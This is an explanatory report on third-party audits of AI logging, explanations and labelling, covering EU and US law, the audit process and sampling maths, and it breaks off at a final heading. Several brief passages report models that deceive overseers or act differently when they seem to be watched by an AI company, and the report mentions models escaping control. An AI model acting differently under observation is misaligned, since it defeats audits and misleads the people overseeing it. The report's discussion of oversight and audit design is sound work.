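# Third-party audits of AI transparency: logging, explanation and labelling

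## What an AI transparency audit is

An AI transparency audit is a check by an outside body on whether an AI system's records, explanations and labels are what its maker says they are. The auditor compares the company's claims with stated criteria, such as a law or a technical standard, and reports a conclusion. Companies claim, for example, that their system records every decision, that the reasons it gives are the real ones, and that people know when they are reading text from a machine. People outside the company can rarely tell whether such claims are true.

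No established audit covers records, explanations and labels together. Auditors already do some parts of this work, laws and draft standards call for others, and some exist only in research.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank uses an AI system that it bought from a software company. One part of the system, a scoring model, uses her income, debts, address and payment history to calculate a score of 540, below the bank's cut-off of 600. An employee confirms the refusal, and another part of the system, a language model (software that generates text), writes her a letter. The letter cites her existing debts as the main reason and includes a line at the bottom disclosing that the bank used AI in the decision.

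Under EU law, the software company is the provider, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The bank is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

An auditor could start with the log, the automatic, time-ordered record of events in the system. For this application, it might hold the time, the version of the scoring model, the input data, the score, the cut-off and the employee's confirmation. A good log provides traceability, which means that someone can reconstruct a year later how the system was working that morning. A poor log might lack the model version, so nobody can rerun the case, or be stored in a database where engineers can change old entries.

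The explanation is the sentence about her debts. It can be false even if nobody lied. Perhaps the score depended mostly on her short stay at her current address, but the language model was given only the application and the refusal, and generated a plausible reason. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the output. If a single language model had both made the decision and written the letter, its account would be a self-explanation, which would be harder to check.

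The notice is the line at the foot of the letter. The auditor checks whether every applicant gets it and whether an ordinary reader would see and understand it. The letter may also carry a machine-readable mark, which is a signal in or attached to the text that software can detect, such as a watermark. A visible label is a notice telling a person that content is AI-generated or altered.

A bank could keep a perfect log and still give false reasons for its decisions. Checking those reasons is much harder without a decent log, though, because the auditor needs the original data and model version to rerun the decision.

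### Audit, evaluation, verification and certification

People use these words loosely, often interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a vocabulary for outside checks on the companies that build the most capable AI models, and most of it also applies to banks.

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. For example, an auditor could verify that refusals are logged by checking that there is a log entry for each of a day's refusal letters. "Evaluation" means measuring or analysing the properties of a system, or of the organisation that runs it. An auditor could evaluate the scoring model by running 5,000 invented applicants through it to see which inputs change the score. "Assessment" means any activity that involves verification, evaluation or both.

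An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets applicable standards. Assurance is the confidence that the audit's conclusion gives, and its level varies between audits. Unlike an evaluation, which can simply report a number, an audit must also judge whether that number is good enough.

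Certification adds a formal statement, often a certificate with an expiry date, that a product or organisation meets a set of requirements. The certifier normally relies on an audit or tests. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, describes some current policy proposals to set up "independent verification organizations" that would certify AI models against specific claims or requirements.

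Who does the checking also matters. In an internal check, the software company's own staff or the bank's internal auditors examine the system. In a customer-led check, the bank examines the software company, usually under a clause in the purchase contract. In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the seller nor the buyer does the examining. Insiders can see nearly everything but have reasons to be lenient. A customer wants a system that works, but may care less about whether refused applicants are told the truth. Third parties may be free of such interests, but as Brundage and colleagues point out, they often lack the access they need.

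### Claim, criteria, evidence, conclusion

Any audit, of a company's accounts or of its AI, has these four parts.

The claim comes from the auditee, the organisation under audit. It can be explicit, such as "Our system logs every credit decision", or implicit, as when an organisation sells a regulated product and thereby implies that it complies with the law.

The criteria are whatever the auditor judges the claim against: a law, a standard or a published promise. The phrase "every credit decision" is nearly a criterion in itself, since one missing entry refutes the claim. "Meaningful explanations" is less specific, so the auditor must first turn it into a requirement that the system could fail. For example, in 95 of 100 sampled letters, the main reason given must be one of the two inputs that lowered the score most. A company that sets these thresholds itself can make them easy to meet.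 Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to define the measures and criteria, not merely confirm results on measures that the company picked.

Evidence can be log entries, test results, documents or interviews. It is more reliable when the auditee did not prepare it for the audit. For example, the count from the bank's mailing system is a better check of whether the log is complete than a summary from the team that runs the log.

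The audit's conclusion should be narrow enough to be true. An auditor could support "In a sample of 400 refusals from March, each had a log entry, and 31 entries lacked the model version", which a reader can act on, but not a claim as broad as "The bank's AI is transparent".

### What the auditor can see

With the lightest form of access, often called black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer would. Even so, the auditor can test the loan system by inventing an applicant, changing one fact at a time and watching the score. If removing the applicant's debts barely changes the score but a longer stay at the same address changes it a lot, the reason in the letter is suspect. The test reveals few trade secrets. But the auditor sees no logs and has to trust that the system answering the queries is the one that refused the loan.

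An auditor with internal access to the model can inspect its parameters (the numbers set during training) and intermediate calculations. The auditor could load the version in use on the day, feed in the applicant's data from the log and work out how much each input contributed to the score of 540. This is almost enough to establish why a simple scoring model gave that score, but the analysis is far harder for a large language model.

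Access to documents and staff covers design papers, update records, complaint files, the list of people who can edit the log, and interviews with those who run the system. An engineer might mention that a nightly clean-up job deletes some entries, which auditors could not discover by querying the system. This is probably the most important kind of access for auditing logs and notices.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of leading AI developers to have all of this, including records of training and of the company's internal decisions, in proportion to the audit's scope and the level of confidence it must provide. To protect secrets, they suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI tool summarise material too sensitive to hand over. Current practice falls well short of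 this, and most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and products. When developers do give assessors greater access, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can influence the work's timing, its scope and what the assessor may publish.

The bank's case is more complicated because its software company may well have built the letter-writing part on a third firm's language model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. That seems too strong for the log, which an auditor can compare with events without knowing how the model was trained, but the argument is more convincing for the explanation.

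### Why publication does not settle the matter, and why an audit may not either

A company could publish more information, such as test results, technical documentation and a description of how its logs work. This would help by giving an auditor claims to test, but it would not show that the claims are true. The bank cannot publish its log, which is full of customers' financial data. The software company will not want to publish its scoring model, which competitors could copy and applicants could game. Brundage and colleagues also note that many relevant details about AI developers are legitimately confidential or take an expert to interpret. They add that public accounts of tests rarely give enough detail for a reader to know the exact test conditions, whether the results hold more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

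As evidence that outsiders find faults, they cite tests in which the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation identified safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Those are government bodies looking for dangerous flaws, so the example applies only loosely to private firms checking logs and letters. Several co-authors also work for organisations that assess AI systems, and would gain from more demand for audits.

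The opposing worry is that audits give false comfort. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which does not reject outside assessment, argues that a badly designed audit system could miss the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, and "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change much about how employers behave.

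This could happen with the loan. An auditor confirms that each refusal has a log entry, and the bank puts "independently audited" on its website. The applicant reads that and believes the sentence about her debts, which nobody checked. The auditor's finding and the bank's claim are both accurate, but the audit has left her worse off, because without it she might have complained.

Audits can also go out of date. If the software company updates the scoring model in April, an audit of the March version no longer covers the system in use. Brundage and colleagues concede that a correct conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They propose attaching explicit conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when a key condition no longer holds. They also worry about audits turning into a box-ticking exercise. Both camps therefore think that a poor audit can mislead, and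 their remaining disagreement is over whether companies and lawmakers will pay for good ones.

### The EU timetable

Many of the criteria for a case like the loan will come from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, with a general start date of 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act to postpone several duties. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Lawmakers said they delayed the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They also gave providers of existing generative systems four extra months to mark their output, to avoid disrupting the market.

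| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of generative AI systems new to the market from that date | Mark output so that software can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated |
| 2 August 2026 | Deployers | Visibly label deepfakes, and certain AI-written text on matters of public interest |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers of generative AI systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Mark output in the same way |
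| 2 December 2027 | Providers and deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems | Build in automatic logging, keep the logs, and tell people when such a system helps to decide about them |
| 2 August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems under EU product safety law | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs |

The last row is also the last main milestone in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

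"High-risk" is a legal category that includes systems that judge a person's creditworthiness, as the leasing industry's federation noted in Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The bank's scoring model therefore belongs in the December 2027 row. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out the detailed duties. Under Article 12, the software company must build the system to be able to record events automatically, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". Under Article 26, most deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, while a bank keeps them with the records that financial services law already requires. Article 26 also requires the bank to tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system.

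The letter comes under Article 50, which already applies. The provider of the text generator must mark its output, a duty that has also covered older systems since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The bank does not have to put a visible Article 50 label on the letter because the letter is private, and that duty covers only text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*).

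If a provider lawfully puts a type and model of high-risk system on the market before the Act's high-risk rules start to apply, those rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that buys a scoring system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design may therefore stay outside the Act's logging duties for years. An auditor would have to judge the bank's log against financial services law, a voluntary standard or the bank's own promises.

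## Who carries out AI audits and who requires them

The bank could hire any of at least five kinds of firm to check its loan system. They come from different trades and sell different things.

### The suppliers

Accounting firms apply the methods of financial auditing to AI. The four largest, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, all sell some form of AI assurance. Their core skill is testing controls, the procedures an organisation uses to ensure that something does or does not happen, such as letting only two named engineers delete log entries. The usual product for technology companies is a SOC 2 report, an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls over security and related matters. The bank could use such a report to check whether the software company guards its log database, but not whether the applicant's debts were the real reason for her refusal.

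BSI, the British national standards body, and Schellman, a US cybersecurity assessment firm, certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certificate covers policies, responsibilities and risk reviews. The standard also covers event logs, but a certifier mainly checks whether the company has a sensible process for keeping them, and looks much less at whether the entries are complete.

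Specialist algorithm auditors examine one system in one use, often to see whether its scores differ by race or sex. They include BABL AI and ORCAA, which the mathematician Cathy O'Neil founded. New York City's law on hiring tools has created work for such auditors. They are probably the closest fit for auditing the loan system, since they are used to investigating what a score depends on.

Frontier-model evaluators test the most capable models, usually by agreement with the developer, though much of this work is evaluation rather than audit. METR, a Californian nonprofit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete by itself. Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them.

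The last kind works for insurers. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells insurance for AI and has its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which companies can be certified against. The categories overlap here, since AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, now have a joint product that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retests of the agents, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance.

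The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that promotes auditing, though it often appears in lists of AI auditors. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-founded it in 2025. AVERI does not want to audit companies as a business, but Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*. Its staff helped to write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard. Brundage considers AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one that would settle, for example, when auditors may see information about training and whether they should work on company laptops.

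### The size of the market

The best available count of firms supplying AI assurance is for the UK. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the country, of which only 84 specialised in AI assurance. Together the 524 firms employed about 12,600 people and generated about £1 billion in gross value added, which is roughly a firm's sales minus what it spends on outside goods and services.

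These figures are a poor measure of auditing itself because the department counted software tools and consultancy as well as independent checks. The number of firms that could give a third-party opinion on the bank's log must be much smaller than 524. The estimate is also two years old, and it comes from a department that wants the industry to grow.

There seems to be no comparable official count for the United States, only scattered figures from people in the field. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, towards a $13 million target to pay for 14 staff and two years of work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that he had audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks an audit team needs an expert for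 every role on the development team, which would make each audit of a large developer a big undertaking. Kahn also reports that the few people with the right mix of technical and governance skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing.

### Illinois orders the first audits

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. California and New York already had laws covering these companies, but neither requires such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

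Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit duty falls on a "large frontier developer". Such a company must meet two thresholds:

- It has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.
- Together with its affiliates, it had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

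The law almost certainly doesn't cover the company that sold the bank its scoring model, but it may well cover the developer of the language model used to write the letters.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

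Each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with one section of the Act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the Act's duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the Act's obligations in general.

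The framework must address ten topics, including the security of unreleased models and the company's response to incidents, but the developer sets its own danger thresholds. The auditor will therefore judge each company largely against its own promises, and a cautious firm with ambitious promises could look worse than a lax one with vague promises.

The auditor's report must contain:

- a finding on whether the developer has substantially complied
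- any material departures from the requirements, with explanations and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce them
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information that the auditor reviewed
- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest they have and how the firm manages such conflicts
- the lead auditor's signature.

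To produce the audit report, the auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must put a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

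A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so developers may well worry more about the published report than about the fine.

### Other American states

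Virginia's HB 797, which is sometimes grouped with the Illinois law, orders a study and does not require anyone to undergo an audit. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs the commission to study whether a framework for "independent verification organizations" is feasible, covering the risks of AI in the state, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do and what it would cost. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from a group that campaigns for such laws, describes the bill as directing a legislative commission to investigate and recommend legislation to license AI auditors, but licensing comes up only if the commission decides to recommend a framework. The legislature added $25,000 to the commission's budget for the work and set a deadline of 1 November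 2026 for the report.

In September 2026, California enacted two laws that create a state registry of AI auditors and a process for setting their standards, StateScoop reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a much stronger proposal, AB 1, the ASSURE Act. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it would place state-assigned evaluators inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Illinois, by contrast, lets developers pick their own auditors. A companion bill, SB 27, would make developers report every month how they divide their computing power between safety, research and customers, with independent verification of the figures, according to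 Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Neither bill creates any duty yet.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September that AI companies voluntarily embed evaluators. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because evaluators who share an office with staff come to think like them. State assignment would settle who picks the evaluators, but they would still work alongside company staff.

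### Washington

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan draft from June that has not been formally introduced, includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. According to Newsweek, it would also override, for three years after enactment, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed that wording in 2027, the override could well cover the Illinois audits just as they were due to start. Illinois law allows a developer to comply with an equivalent federal regime instead, provided that regime also requires independent audits.

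President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets the government spend up to a month vetting advanced models for national security risks before their release. Newsday (2026) reported that participation is voluntary. Because the government does the vetting, the order creates no obvious work for private auditors.

Trump signed the two-page White House accord of 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended access to other systems, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports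 and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord has no legal force. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms in much the same way. Desai criticises the third layer because the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise, one with a rigorous audit and the other with a friendly consultant and a narrow brief. Desai would like accreditation to be part of the remedy. Schellman, as an accredited firm, could benefit from that, but the accord does leave this gap.

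### Why the EU creates less demand than people think

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a "conformity assessment" before they go on the market, but for most of them the assessment doesn't have to be external. Article 43 lets the provider do it alone for almost every use on the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, hiring and access to public benefits. Kahn is therefore mistaken in writing that systems for uses such as underwriting loans must undergo an external assessment.

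For the loan system, the software company would check its own quality management system against the Act, compare its technical documentation with the high-risk requirements, and confirm that it designed and monitors the system as the documentation describes. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. No one outside the company has to see any of this unless a national authority decides to inspect.

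There are two main exceptions. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, must use a "notified body", an outside certifier designated by a national government, unless they have fully applied the official technical standards or common specifications. AI inside products already covered by EU safety law follows the existing procedure for the product. Many medical devices already need assessment by a notified body, such as BSI. These exceptions bring certification bodies real business, but they don't cover banks.

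The marking and labelling duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act require no conformity assessment. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the largest general-purpose models provides for outside evaluators, to whom developers must give free access. These evaluators assess "systemic risk", which is closer to the subject of the Illinois law than to the explanation in a refusal letter. The EU's separate rules for very large online platforms require yearly outside audits.

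### Insurers, buyers and investors

Private demand is harder to measure. Brundage told Kahn that businesses buying AI may insist on audits, that insurers could make them a condition of cover, and that investors might want one before investing very large sums. Nearly all of this is a forecast, and Brundage's institute, which counts AIUC among its donors, exists to bring it about. The joint product from AIUC and the accountants is better evidence of demand, since two organisations are at least offering something they expect customers to pay for.

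A private contract can require an audit that the law does not. The bank could refuse to buy the scoring system until an outsider had confirmed that its logs identify the model version, or that the letters give the true reason for a refusal. An insurer covering the bank against claims from wrongly refused applicants might want the same. However, both would be protecting themselves rather than the applicants.

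### Which demands reach logs, explanations and labels

The laws and commitments that call for outside auditors mostly concern catastrophic risks, while the EU law that covers logging and labelling mostly does not require outside audits.

| Source of demand | Position in December 2026 | Outside check? | Bearing on logs, explanations and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Yes, every year | Catastrophic risk only; the auditor may need internal safety records |
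| Virginia HB 797 | Law | No, only a study | None yet |
| California ASSURE Act | Bill | Yes, by state-assigned evaluators | Catastrophic risk and incidents |
| Federal draft | Not introduced | Has a subtitle on independent verification | Concerns frontier models |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Yes, on undefined terms | Activity logs, indirectly |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Law; most duties start in 2027 or 2028 | Mostly no | Logs and notices directly; also explanations of some decisions |
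| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force | No | Marks and labels directly |
| Insurers and buyers | Contract by contract | If the customer insists | Whatever the contract covers |

An audit of catastrophic risk under the accord can also test logging. To find out whether a company would notice its model breaking into someone else's computers, an auditor has to examine the records of what the model did and whether anyone reads them. These records cover a developer's models rather than a bank's decisions. No American measure in the table would similarly lead an auditor to test explanations, such as by checking whether the sentence about the applicant's debts was true.

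### Should the mandate wait for the profession?

Whitford (2026) reported in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* that, by August 2026, proposals for third-party auditors had set off a debate in the United States about how to hold AI companies to account. Part of the debate is about timing. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) presented accounting readers with a column whose summary line contains the objection that the Illinois law requires an audit and describes "a profession that does not exist".

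The law tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but Krywko found no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. In August the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that leading models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and answer more cautiously when the user seems to work for an AI company. An auditor could therefore run a flawless test and still get a misleading result. Even Brundage, who wants many more audits, worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make money.

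The argument for mandating audits early is that professions rarely develop without customers. Firms will not train frontier-AI auditors for clients who may never come, and developers have little reason to open their files to outsiders while they can decline. Brundage also fears that without an early mandate, one will come late. Brundage asked several AI systems to score technologies by how much outside scrutiny they receive, and found that scrutiny tends either to increase slowly over decades or to jump after an accident that kills many people. The exercise is rough, and Brundage tells readers not to take the details too seriously, but the history of financial auditing fits the pattern. The United States set up its public overseer of auditors only after Enron and similar scandals. To address the shortage of auditors, Brundage suggests mixed teams from audit firms, security testers, AI safety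 nonprofits and universities.

A middle course is to build the supply of verifiers first and leave participation voluntary. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* sets out a model in which government defines the safety outcomes, licensed private verifiers compete to check them, and AI companies opt in to gain a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Fathom promotes this model and helps to fund AVERI. It celebrated the Virginia study as the first legislative step towards the model (Fathom, 2026). The model's weakness is that the companies with the most to hide can choose not to take part.

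Illinois's law mainly requires auditors to check whether a developer published its framework, ran the assessments it promised and gave someone the authority to stop a release. Existing assurance firms could check most of this from documents and controls, with some technical help. The critics are right that nobody has an agreed method for judging whether those assessments would catch a dangerous model, but the law mostly doesn't require that. The audits are therefore feasible by 2028, and the greater danger is that readers will take "substantially complied" to mean that a model is safe.

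Developers and auditors have about 18 months between the signing and the first deadline, and Levi and colleagues suggest that developers use some of that time for a trial audit. Each report must describe its methods and be made public, so other auditors will be able to see how the early audits were done, except where details are redacted.

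## How an audit runs, from scope to opinion

Suppose the bank hires an audit firm to check one sentence on its website, "We log all decisions." *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), gives accountants a general procedure for auditing anything other than past financial information. The work runs from accepting the client to signing a report, and auditors often have to go back a step when they find something unexpected.

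### Accepting the client and fixing the scope

Under ISAE 3000, an audit firm may accept the bank's job only if it has no reason to doubt its own independence, its team has the right skills and it expects to get the evidence it needs. The audit criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the people who will rely on the report. If the bank wants to withhold the log database, and the auditor believes this would make any conclusion impossible, the auditor must refuse the job unless a law requires the audit. If the auditor accepts, the two sides put the terms in an engagement letter.

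The letter sets the scope: which systems and months the auditor will examine. A company can submit the system most likely to pass, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". The bank might use the same scoring model for personal loans and credit cards but keep the two logs in different databases. An audit of the loan log could be entirely correct but would not cover credit card applicants' records. Desai warns that customers may mistake such limited findings for a broader endorsement.

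Certificates carry the same risk. The *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) of UL Solutions, a US testing and certification company, state that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is no "guarantee of safety, legality, or performance of any specific AI system". Few people who see the certificate on a company's website will have read those terms.

The bank may also try to narrow the scope halfway through, perhaps after the auditor finds gaps in one branch's records. ISAE 3000 allows a change of terms only with a reasonable justification, and the auditor may not disregard evidence already obtained. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope, since some problems appear only during the work.

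### Turning a promise into a test

"We log all decisions" leaves open what counts as a decision, what an entry must contain and which months the bank has in mind. The auditor and the bank might settle on this:

- Population: every approval or refusal of a personal loan that the bank sent to an applicant, 24,000 letters in all
- Period: 1 January to 30 June 2026
- Requirement: a log entry with the time, model version, input data, score, cut-off and employee's confirmation
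- Tolerated failure rate: 5%, tested at 95% confidence

The 5% comes from financial auditing. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an auditor who relies heavily on a sample might tolerate a failure rate of 5% or less. If the auditor also relies on other tests, 10% or more might be reasonable. These figures are examples for auditors of company accounts, and they may be too generous for an AI log, since 5% of 24,000 decisions is 1,200.

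A claim about "all" decisions is strictly false if even one fails, and a sample cannot prove that none did. The bank could weaken its claim to "at least 95% of decisions", or the auditor could check every decision. If the mailing system and the log use the same application numbers, a computer can match all 24,000 letters to their log entries. The auditor then needs a sample only for slower checks, such as comparing the input data with an applicant's paperwork.

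Both sides should settle these terms before anyone sees a result. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a practice from the sciences in which the auditor writes down the questions, measures and pass mark in advance. This stops either side from changing the pass mark later.

### Agreeing access

For this audit, the auditor needs to read the log database and mailing records, see the system's settings and talk to the staff who run it. Documents alone may not be enough. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that handing over a million documents has the same effect as handing over none.

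Brundage and colleagues want the access agreement to cover how the auditor may use and store information, and to provide for quick, independent mediation of disputes. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors do.

ISAE 3000 also requires the auditor to ask the bank for a signed statement that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. The statement is weak evidence on its own, and the auditor must compare it with the other evidence. But if the bank knowingly withholds relevant information, a named person has signed a false statement.

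### Design first, then operation

The auditor first asks whether a control would work if everyone followed it. Suppose the bank's system sends the letter and then writes the log entry. If the connection drops in between, the applicant gets a letter that the log doesn't record. That is a design fault, even if the existing entries look clean. A better system would send the letter only after confirming that the log entry was stored.

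The auditor then checks that the control exists as described. For a high level of assurance, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to do more than ask the people in charge. The auditor could cut the connection in a test copy of the system and see whether the letter still goes out.

A well-designed control can still fail in use. Someone may have switched off the hold one weekend to clear a backlog. The auditor therefore needs evidence from the whole six months, not just the fortnight auditors were on site, when staff were taking extra care.

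Tests of AI models also need both kinds of check. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes a methodology review from a replication. In a methodology review, the assessor judges whether a developer's test measures what it is supposed to measure, but can't catch mistakes that arise only when someone runs the test. In a replication, the assessor runs the test again, which often reveals errors in the original work or results that change with small changes in a prompt's wording. A replication may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, which assessors often struggle to get. Even then, the results may not match exactly, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently.

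### How many items to check

Let p be the true share of decisions without a proper log entry. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants the failure rate at which a completely clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of the n sampled items fails, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain limit. That limit is roughly 3/n unless the sample is small.

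| Clean items needed | Failure rate ruled out | The same rate among 24,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 1,200 failures |
| 299 | 1% | 240 failures |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 24 failures |

"95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were as high as the one ruled out, the auditor would draw a sample with no failures at most one time in 20. Audit firms typically work at 90% to 95% confidence. Ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 59 clean items at 95% confidence and 45 at 90%. The size of the population hardly matters unless it is small, so 59 items are enough for either 24,000 decisions or 2.4 million.

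The PCAOB gives almost the same example, in which 60 items with no failures can support a 5% limit but two or more failures may well not. It leaves a single failure to the auditor's judgement. But with one failure in 60, the true rate could still be as high as 7.7%, which is above the limit. An auditor who planned to allow one failure would need 93 items to rule out a 5% rate. An auditor can't fix a bad result by adding items until the sample passes, because the extra chances to pass reduce the confidence below 95%.

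If the bank can't produce the evidence for a chosen item, the auditor usually counts that item as a failure, because otherwise the bank could improve its score by losing files.

### What a random sample misses

Random samples are poor at finding rare failures. If one decision in 10,000 goes wrong, a sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including a failure. Failures that are clustered together are also easy to miss. Suppose the log lost one day's entries in the 181-day period, and the bank made about the same number of decisions each day. A sample of 59 would have a 28% chance of including at least one decision from that day.

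Deliberate concealment is worse, because the arithmetic holds only if every failure is equally likely to be selected and the auditor recognises the ones that are. If an employee deletes an entry, no sample drawn from the log can include it. For the same problem in financial audits, the PCAOB's standard has auditors sample from a source in which the missing items would appear, which is why the bank's auditor starts from the letters. A forged entry is harder to catch, since it may be sampled and still pass. The auditor has to look for signs of tampering, for instance by examining what the people with permission to change entries did.

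A language model may behave differently during a test. Chiodo's remedy is to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, the lab that reported such differences in August, told Krywko that random sampling of real interactions doesn't help people anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. The bank can learn from a sample of real letters how often its explanations went wrong in March, but an auditor has to invent difficult cases to find out what could go wrong later.

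### From failures to a conclusion

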